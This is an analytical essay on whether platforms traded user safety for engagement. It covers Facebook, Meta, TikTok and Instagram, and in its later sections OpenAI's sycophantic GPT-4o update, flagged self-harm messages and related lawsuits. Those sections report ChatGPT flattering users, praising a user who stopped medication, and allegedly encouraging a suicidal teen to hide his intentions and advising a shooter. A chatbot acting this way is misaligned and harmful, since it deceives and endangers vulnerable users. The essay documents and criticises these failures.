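Facebook had already faced a similar dispute over its news feed. In January 2018 the company announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that got friends and relatives talking. Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021, copied thousands of pages of internal documents that showed what followed, and Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported on them in The Wall Street Journal that September. Before an adjustment for how well the people knew each other, the new formula gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment 5, and a substantial comment 30.

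Quarrels produce many long comments. Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation and violent or toxic posts were unusually common among reshares. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new formula pushed them towards attacking their opponents, and one Polish party's staff estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%.

The researchers traced part of the problem to a term in the ranking score called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), which predicted how much other people would comment on and share a post if the person seeing it passed it on. In tests, lowering this term for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Staff then proposed lowering it more widely. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, wrote in April 2020 that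 Zuckerberg would not go ahead if there was "a material tradeoff" with MSI.

Her note is good evidence that Facebook limited what it would lose, but it doesn't show what the limit was, because it doesn't define "material". Facebook replied publicly that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. That reply addresses polarisation in general, not the specific change the staff had proposed, which had already reduced false posts on two subjects. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

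Fear that a fix will reduce use can also delay one that turns out not to. Lieff Cabraser's brief quotes an employee's complaint that Facebook counted an angry reaction as four times as important as a like, although Zuckerberg himself had suggested using the reaction to show dislike. In October 2021 the Washington Post reported, based on Haugen's documents, that staff had argued over such weights for years. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. When the company cut the weight to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and used Facebook as much as before, which a test could have shown earlier.

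### A strong demotion and a weaker one

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) covers a series of experiments that Facebook staff summarized internally in November 2020. The experiments compared a fix that reduced use of Facebook with one that did not. Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and posts that many people saw were more likely to be rated bad. For the first fix, engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate as bad for the world, then ranked those posts lower in the feed. This worked, but people opened Facebook less often. Staff described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

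The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. A mild demotion often leaves the order of the feed unchanged. Suppose a post that users would call bad for the world scores 0.9 and a harmless one scores 0.6 (invented numbers). Halving the first score to 0.45 puts the harmless post on top, but cutting it by a fifth, to 0.72, does not. Facebook approved this second version, which left a larger number of objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

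A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never changed the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the people talking to the newspaper had no authority over such decisions. His first point is compatible with the summary, which shows only that the team tried again because of the lost sessions. Roose and colleagues don't give the size of the drop, so the loss Facebook avoided may have been large or trivial.

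Users' verdicts are an imperfect measure of harm, since users could easily rate an accurate report of a massacre as bad for the world. Even so, Facebook thought the posts worth demoting as long as people didn't open the app less often. Under the coding rule, this clears the company of bad intent because it adopted a fix that didn't reduce app use, even though it rejected a better one that did.

### Scam advertising

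Fraudulent advertisements differ from the other harms because the person causing the harm pays Meta directly. Horwitz, by then at Reuters, obtained internal documents about these advertisements. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the reports from late 2025. In late 2024, Meta estimated that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to give a better one.

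According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. Over six months, Meta earned about $3.5 billion from just the scam advertisements with a higher legal risk. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge had told staff to be cautious because "we have specific revenue guardrails".

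The limit was probably looser than these two sums suggest. Meta sells advertising space by auction, so when it blocks a scammer, the next bidder gets the space. To use invented figures, if the scammer would have paid $10 and the next bidder pays $9, Meta loses $1. At that rate, it could remove $1.35 billion worth of scam advertisements for $135 million. Meta also planned to cut the share of revenue from prohibited advertisements from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a 0.15% limit if every blocked advertisement left an empty space.

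Meta refused to check the identity of every advertiser, a much more expensive fix. Taiwan and Singapore required these checks by law, and Meta's tests there showed an immediate fall in scam advertisements of up to 29%. Checking advertisers worldwide would have cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. Policy staff planned to announce the change in 2025, but leaders changed their minds, and Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

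Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet", and that 70% of Meta's revenue already comes from advertisers it considers verified. A 29% cut would indeed leave most of the scams in place. But Meta's analysts also found that when Taiwan's rules blocked an advertisement, the system showed it more often in other countries, so Meta recovered much of the revenue and people elsewhere saw the scams. Verifying advertisers everywhere would prevent this, but Meta would lose the revenue it had recovered.

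Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers is stronger evidence because the fix had already worked at scale. Horwitz and Tham reported that 19% of Meta's revenue from these advertisers, more than $3 billion a year, came from scams and other banned advertisements aimed at people abroad. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Then, after what a document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to 16%.

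Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Even if he did, that doesn't explain why Meta also shelved other measures that had worked in tests. In May 2025 an employee asked whether Meta would punish Chinese partners whose accounts carried a large share of the banned advertisements. A colleague answered that it wouldn't, because "the revenue impact is too high".

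Meta did accept some lost revenue. It charges suspected fraudsters more to advertise, and Stone said that this reduced scam reports and slightly reduced total advertising revenue. He also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. These are the company's own claims, and the second depends on how many people report scams, but together with the targets they show that Meta was willing to reduce fraud gradually, at a pace that protected its revenue.

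### Time limits that hardly limited anything

TikTok tried to reduce compulsive use with a tool that, by default, prompted teenagers after 60 minutes a day. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), drawing on documents from lawsuits by US states, reported that in tests the tool cut teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. According to the complaint, TikTok did not revisit the issue. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) quotes a project manager who described the goal as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

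ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* adds that public trust was the first of three measures of success, none of which was screen time. The lawsuit also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. Taken literally, this means TikTok was prepared to lose almost eleven minutes a day per teenager before it changed anything, a far larger share of users' time than Instagram lost to Daisy. The tool reduced use by only a minute and a half, so nobody can tell whether TikTok would have accepted a larger loss.

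TikTok replied that the states had cherry-picked quotations and taken old documents out of context. That is hard to apply to the test result, because a fall from 108.5 to 107 minutes means much the same in any context. An ineffective first attempt is forgivable, but if TikTok then stopped looking for a better fix, as the states allege, its inaction over the following months is evidence that it was unwilling to solve the problem.

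Instagram had a similar tool called Take a Break, which suggested that users close the app after a set time. Lieff Cabraser's brief alleges that leaders would not let the team even test a version that was on by default for new teenage users, because it would look bad to withdraw a safety feature later. Instagram therefore launched Take a Break in 2021 as an opt-in feature. Before the launch, staff had predicted that more than 99% of teenagers wouldn't use it.

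Teenagers' use of Instagram's Take a Break feature was 1.8% at one point, according to an internal document that Michigan Public (2026) reported on from the states' trial in Oakland. Mosseri testified that "most teens didn't want it" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), but in 2021 he had written that more than 90% of teenagers who turned the feature on kept it on. Both statements can be true, but most people never change a default, so low use of an optional feature is weak evidence of what they want. Instagram turned the feature on for all teenagers in late 2024, and Mosseri said this made the 1.8% figure moot. The states' lawyer pointed out that the states had already sued by then.

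### Comparing the prices

| Fix | Reported benefit | Reported cost | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private accounts for teenagers | 5.4 million fewer unwanted interactions a day | 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year | Refused twice in 2020, launched a weaker version in 2021 and the full one in 2024 |
| Hidden like counts | 0.10 points less negative comparison | 1% of advertising revenue, 0.29% of time spent | Made it optional |
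| Ignoring predicted resharing | Less false content | Unknown loss of interactions | Limited it to civic and health posts |
| Strong demotion of posts "bad for the world" | Fewer such posts | Unknown loss of sessions | Shipped a milder version |
| Verifying every advertiser | Up to 29% fewer scam advertisements | $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue | Verified all advertisers only where the law required it |
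| Special team for Chinese advertisers | Banned share of revenue down from 19% to 9% | At most about 1.1% of revenue | Disbanded the team |
| TikTok's 60-minute prompt | 1.5 minutes less use a day | 1.4% of teenagers' time | Kept it and didn't strengthen it |

The 1.1% for China is too high because it leaves out what other buyers would have paid for the space. The cost of the private accounts can also be roughly estimated. Facebook earned about $164 per user in the United States and Canada in 2020. If every lost teenager had been worth that much, the first year's loss would have been about $246 million, or just under 0.3% of the company's revenue. On these figures, Meta turned down several fixes that would each have cost it around 1% of revenue or less.

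These fixes can be compared only roughly. A teenager who never joins Instagram may also be missing as an adult, so the growth team was worried about losing decades of use rather than one year's advertising. Some of the losses were measured in experiments and others were forecast, and the team that forecast the loss of teenagers would have missed its own targets if the forecast came true. The benefits have no common unit. Nobody can say how many unwanted messages are as bad as a tenth of a point of social comparison, so a company that rejected a 1% loss for one and a 0.3% loss for the other hasn't revealed a consistent limit on what it will accept. TikTok looks more generous than Meta in the table only because its fix barely worked.

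Meta put one trade-off between safety and growth in writing. Lieff Cabraser's brief cites a technical document that allowed a ranking change to worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers, but by only 0.1% for users in general. Meta's expert witness conceded that this could plausibly protect teenagers less than it should. The higher limit may have an innocent explanation, since results for a smaller group vary more by chance and a 0.1% limit for teenagers would have blocked many harmless changes. But a company worried about teenagers could have solved that problem by running longer tests.

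### Other explanations for the refusals

The companies may have rejected some of these fixes because they were too weak to be worthwhile. This is most plausible for Daisy, since many reasonable managers would hesitate to give up 1% of revenue for a tenth of a point. But Meta then chose an optional version with less than a hundredth of the benefit. If the full version did too little to justify a launch, so did the optional one, whose main advantage was that it cost almost nothing.

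Other fixes had costs that don't appear in the usage figures. For example, private accounts make it harder for a teenager with an unusual hobby to find friends. Instagram's researchers made a similar argument in an April 2020 note opposing private accounts as the default for teenagers. But leaders had asked them for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made", so the note isn't good evidence of why Meta refused the change.

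Stricter rules on scams would also hurt some honest businesses. Meta bans an advertiser only when its software is at least 95% certain of fraud. If Meta banned ten advertisers at 90% certainty, it would on average stop nine frauds and ban one honest business. Many people would accept that trade, but a company could refuse it for reasons other than revenue.

Companies may also reject or weaken fixes for political reasons. Roose and colleagues reported that Facebook's policy executives limited a tool against posts that provoke hateful comments, and vetoed one that would have told users when they had interacted with false news, because both would have affected right-wing publishers or their readers more. Rosen disputed this, saying that the second tool hadn't worked as well as hoped and that the first could punish publishers for their followers' behaviour. Neither case is evidence of how much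 usage or revenue Facebook would give up, whichever account is right.

Executives may also have doubted that the harm was real. Zuckerberg apparently did in Daisy's case, and staff recorded that Instagram would need stronger evidence than it had presented to him in February 2020. It is much harder to believe that executives doubted the harm from unwanted messages, which Rosen had described to Mosseri in 2018, or from scams, which Meta's staff had counted in billions a day.

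Even with Daisy, Meta was more sceptical about benefits than about costs. A controlled test had shown that hiding likes made people feel slightly better, but Meta's leaders asked for more proof. Yet in 2020 Meta stopped private accounts because of a predicted 2.2% loss of teenage users, against the advice of five other teams. That prediction was extrapolated five years ahead.

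## Warnings about chatbots: the GPT-4o update and users flagged as at risk

When Meta's executives considered a fix, they usually had numbers for both the benefit and the loss. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers had test results showing that users liked a new version of ChatGPT, but only a vague impression from some of the staff who had talked to it that something was wrong. OpenAI launched the new version anyway and withdrew it within days.

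### How the update reached users

OpenAI often tests small changes to a model individually before combining them. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new reward for thumbs-up ratings had probably added to the problem.

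Small changes can add up like this. In the invented example of the business plan, the frank answer beat the flattering one by 0.10 points. If three changes each shifted the scores by 0.04 points towards the flattering answer, each would pass its own test, because the frank answer would still win by 0.06. With all three, the flattering answer would win by 0.02.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, describes the launch of the GPT-4o update using interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some given with the company's approval and some anonymously. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it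 daily.

The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH. One member told the reporters that HH felt off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have measured this, and managers relied on the metrics they had. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

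Users noticed the flattery at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, cites a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

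By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Engineers rewrote the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described GG's responses as "more balanced", which was true compared with HH. But Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. It didn't replace GG with GPT-5, a less flattering default, until August.

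### Two readings of the launch

OpenAI and its employees agree on most of this history. OpenAI admits that its tests looked good, that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and that launching it was the wrong call. It concedes that staff had talked about the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but writes that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged it, since some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never reached the people who approved the launch.

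If the managers heard only that the model felt off, they didn't know enough to count as aware of a harm. Testers' impressions are often wrong, and a company that cancelled a launch whenever someone disliked a model's tone would rarely launch anything. OpenAI also withdrew HH even though people in the A/B test had come back to it more often, which a company that cared only about use probably wouldn't have done. This is only modest evidence of willingness, though, because by then OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH.

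The argument for a willingness failure concerns why the managers had so little information. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's own rules barred its models from being sycophantic. *Tech Brief* points to public sets of test questions about sycophancy, and notes that two weeks before the launch the Financial Times reported substantial cuts to OpenAI's safety testing. If OpenAI did without the test to save time, it was ignorant because it was unwilling to spend that time. Diamantis proposes a sliding scale on which a company counts as knowing what it could have worked out with little effort, and on that scale OpenAI comes close to having known.

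Internal records could settle much of this. Georgetown Law asks who authorised the release, what staff had reported beforehand and what threshold the update had to meet.

| Fact | Answer that points to awareness | Answer that points to willingness |
|---|---|---|
| What the Slack messages said before 25 April | Vague complaints about tone | A clear warning about sycophancy, which the people approving the launch had read |
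| Why OpenAI had no launch test | Staff were still building it | A manager had put it off to save time or money |
| What decided the launch | Test scores and users' ratings | The gain in daily return |
| What OpenAI learned about GG afterwards | GG was no worse than older versions | An older version was safer, but people used it less |

The public evidence suggests that awareness failed during the few days of HH. GG matters more because it was the default for much longer. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked staff to look into it. By the end of April he had publicly acknowledged the sycophancy. OpenAI was therefore unaware of the problem for about a month of GG's time as the default, and the problem continued for more than three months after that.

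During those three months OpenAI could have gone back to a version older than GG, but it chose to keep GG's gains. Users also benefited from those gains, so the choice is easier to defend than Instagram's refusal to make teenagers' accounts private. OpenAI was also working on the better fix that became GPT-5. So awareness failed first, and the longest failure was one of either ability or willingness, depending on how much safer the older version would have been. OpenAI's post-mortem explains the few days of HH in detail but leaves out the longer failure because it treats GG as the solution.

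### Earlier warnings about emotional dependence

OpenAI's staff had worried about people depending on chatbots since 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. Replika, an app for creating a chatbot friend, ran on one of OpenAI's models. Many users fell in love with their companions, according to Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed the companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings.

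Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the model. Others replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

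Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI's staff had already observed harm to Replika's users by reading about real people in distress, but harm to ChatGPT's users was still a prediction and so doesn't count as awareness. The ban also dealt with only part of what they had seen, because a chatbot that never writes anything erotic can still become a lonely person's only confidant.

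Google had a similar dispute at about the same time. Two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot called Meena, later renamed LaMDA, and wanted to release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives refused, at least once because the chatbot didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Both also co-wrote Google's 2022 paper on LaMDA, which warned that people might attribute a personality to a chatbot like this and that someone could exploit this to manipulate them.

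Character.AI's founders therefore knew about the general risk before the company had any users. But the reported objections at Google don't mention teenagers becoming dependent on a companion, so they are weak evidence that anyone foresaw the harm that followed. Megan Garcia sued both companies in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI heavily, and alleged that the companies had known the technology was dangerous. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, helped file the first such lawsuits. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had not designed its models. Character.AI had already stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters when the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Because of that agreement, no jury has decided what either company knew and when.

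OpenAI began to measure emotional dependence in 2024, after developing a more lifelike voice for ChatGPT. Some outside testers told the voice "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. That autumn, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long trial with 981 people. To the researchers' surprise, using the voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

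The participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used it more. But OpenAI and MIT published these results in March 2025, a month before HH won its A/B test partly because people came back to it more often. A manager who had read the study would have had reason to treat that gain as a possible warning sign. People can come back every day without talking for hours, so a sensible next step would have been to check whether HH had also increased very heavy use.

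### The later estimates and the "Code Orange"

After launching GPT-5, OpenAI finally estimated how many users might be at risk. A team under Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and a potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

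These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. More than 0.07% of the general population has a psychotic illness, so many of these users were probably ill before they used ChatGPT. The sample was also taken after the launch of GPT-5, which psychiatrists at Stanford had found better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, so the figures are weak evidence about the months when GG was the default. Far more people may also be at risk than are in crisis at any one time. Altman wrote that serious problems affected "a very small percentage" of users, but mental health professionals told the reporters that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, which would be 40 to 120 million of ChatGPT's weekly users.

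Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that customers could soon choose a friendlier personality. The same month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

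The memo is worrying because OpenAI had launched HH six months earlier after it did well on a similar measure. But the memo doesn't show that OpenAI refused a fix. OpenAI could have reached the 5% target by making ChatGPT faster or better at coding, and it had already shown some willingness by launching a less flattering model that some customers disliked. The memo would count against OpenAI's willingness if the company had found that a friendlier personality raised its new measures of sycophancy or distress, and had launched that personality anyway to reach the target.

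### When software flags a message

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI launched HH. The update OpenAI apologised for therefore played no part in his death. He had been using GG and earlier versions.

His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes their allegations. They allege that the company's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. By their account, the flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but the software rated the last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations, at 0% risk. They also allege that ChatGPT's memory included his age.

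The software was unreliable on single messages, but the pattern across the account was much stronger evidence. If the confidence scores were accurate probabilities, at least 100 of his messages would have been real signs of self-harm (158 × 0.5 + 23 × 0.9 ≈ 100). His account would have triggered a rule that alerted a person whenever an account passed 20 flags in a week.

A flag alone reaches only the first level of awareness, because it is a record that perhaps no one has read. It also describes what the user writes, while awareness here means knowing what the system does to the user. To learn that ChatGPT was making things worse, someone would have had to read its replies. According to the user's parents, some of the replies encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family.

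Still, a flag is more than an ordinary log entry, because someone at OpenAI had to decide that self-harm was worth detecting and build software to detect it. Adding up the flags on each account would have taken almost no work. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and weren't searching conversations for signs of distress. The flags therefore seem to have stopped at the first level because OpenAI had given nobody the job of reading them. It is still unclear which scores OpenAI calculated while Raine was alive, since his parents attribute at least the 0% to its Moderation API, which outside developers can also run.

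OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that he had told ChatGPT of repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted. These are serious points about the cause of his death, but they don't help OpenAI much on awareness, because software that directed him to seek help that often must have detected the subject each time.

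OpenAI has also conceded that its safeguards were weaker for users like him. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the safeguards "work best in common, short exchanges" and can become less reliable in long ones. Microsoft had learned much the same about its Bing chatbot more than two years earlier.

The family's lawyers now argue that OpenAI made matters worse on purpose. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users who raised the subject a space to feel "heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the complaint alleges, OpenAI took suicide off its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT only to take extra care. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges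 OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* explains that the lawyers therefore changed their charge from "reckless indifference" to "intentional misconduct".

The new rules do not prove that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement, since a flat refusal may leave a desperate person feeling more alone, and many counsellors would advise listening. The dates are more damaging to OpenAI than the wording of the rules. If OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to listen to suicidal people, it needed to check what happened in long conversations with them, and it had less excuse for not looking at the flags.

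Reading every flagged conversation would have been a large job. Take OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, and suppose software catches 90% of users in crisis and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (the last two numbers are invented). Among 800 million users, it would flag about 504,000 people correctly and 799,000 wrongly each week. At five minutes per person, checking them would take about 2,700 full-time reviewers. OpenAI could hire that many people, but they would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of users who were not in crisis. OpenAI has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents, so inability probably wasn't what had stopped it before.

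Other plaintiffs describe failures at different points. Kristie Carrier alleges that her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the version Alice used is no longer available. According to Tech Observer, Paul Hebert, who writes about dependence on AI, alleges that OpenAI didn't respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025.

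In another case, a person allegedly overruled a correct warning from the software. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) concerns a man who was stalking his former girlfriend. Her lawyers allege that OpenAI's software flagged him in August 2025 for activity involving mass-casualty weapons and shut down his account, and that a member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day, decided the shutdown was a mistake and restored his access, although one chat was titled "Violence list expansion". The woman reported him to OpenAI in November. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

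Her lawyers don't have his chat logs, so they can't show everything the reviewer saw. If the allegation is right, OpenAI flagged his account and an employee reviewed it, but the company still misjudged the danger. That reviewer had authority over one account but not over ChatGPT, so the fourth level of awareness may have been missing even in this case.

### Tumbler Ridge and the value of privacy

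In June 2025 OpenAI flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. OpenAI acknowledges that it banned the account. She opened a second one. On 10 February 2026, at 18, she killed her mother and stepbrother, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and then herself.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's reviewers had recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that company leaders had refused. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal for this allegation, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI called the attack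 "an unspeakable tragedy" and promised to keep working with governments and police. The company has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and their families, arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia.

OpenAI's published rule is to notify police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. When the case became public in February, the company said the account had not met that threshold, and that reporting people too readily can invade their privacy and distress young users and their families.

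That worry is reasonable, because people who plan a massacre are extremely rare. If one user in ten million is planning a killing and OpenAI's software is as accurate as in the previous example, it would correctly flag 72 people a week along with about 800,000 innocent ones. Calling the police about all of them would be absurd, and some innocent people would probably get hurt. But this is a reason not to act on flags alone. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees had reviewed the account, and if the whistleblowers are right, those who had read the conversations wanted to call the police.

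The case is hard to classify as a failure of willingness, because one telephone call would not have reduced OpenAI's usage or revenue. Privacy has some commercial value, since customers might write less if they expected OpenAI to report them, but nobody has shown that this influenced the decision. If leaders refused out of concern for privacy, they may have made a terrible mistake without being greedy. Ability is also relevant, because a ban doesn't stop much if the person can open another account.

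What ChatGPT wrote back also matters. In September the public still didn't know, and the province's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to hand over the chats. Some have since emerged. Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quotes the chatbot as telling the shooter "You can still be twisted" and advising her to be clever about it. If the full transcripts show ChatGPT encouraging her, the case is about harm done by the product as well as a warning that OpenAI didn't pass on.

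OpenAI has faced a related claim over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be much harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had already banned the account.

### The suits by US states

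In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Eight more sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT to the public, especially parents, as safe when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

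The states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also argue that whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had indicated that OpenAI should be aware of the dangers. This is a weaker claim than saying the people in charge knew, and it leaves open whether the warnings reached them. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

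The private cases are further along but have not yet produced trial testimony about what OpenAI's managers knew. By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs include the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, long after OpenAI had replaced GG and announced its improvements. The father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about Stoic philosophy and didn't end the conversation when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.

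The families and OpenAI are still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families want the court to treat it as a product, because a maker can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful and didn't know about the defect. That ruling would make their cases easier to win, but a jury could then find against OpenAI without deciding who had read the warnings.

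## When companies accepted the cost

Meta has accepted a loss to fix a problem at least once. In late 2017, it deliberately cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5%. YouTube, Character.AI and OpenAI have also given up some usage, some users or a planned launch. These cases count against the idea that companies usually lack willingness, unless the losses were smaller than they look or outsiders forced the decision.

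### Bad press and nervous advertisers

In its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) said it had reduced the time people spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. Zuckerberg wanted people to spend more time interacting and less time passively watching. WGBH (2018) reported that he put the reduction at about 5%. Across 1.4 billion daily users, the reduction averaged about two minutes per person, from roughly 43 minutes a day to 41.

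The loss of time was 17 times what Instagram later measured when it hid like counts. If advertising revenue had fallen in proportion, Facebook would have given up about $670 million that quarter. It probably gave up much less, since total revenue was 47% higher than a year earlier. In Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*, the analyst Michael Pachter relayed the company's message that revenue per advertisement had risen a lot and that the declines in engagement "were not meaningful". But Facebook's shares fell almost 5% in after-hours trading, according to City A.M.'s *Facebook beats expectations but worries market with time well spent crusade*.

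Quartz noted that the cut followed a year of controversies over fake news and foreign interference in elections. Facebook published how many hours of use it had lost but did not publish any measure of whether users felt better, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the 5% cut prevented. The video changes were also an early part of Facebook's shift towards "meaningful social interactions", whose ranking formula later rewarded quarrels.

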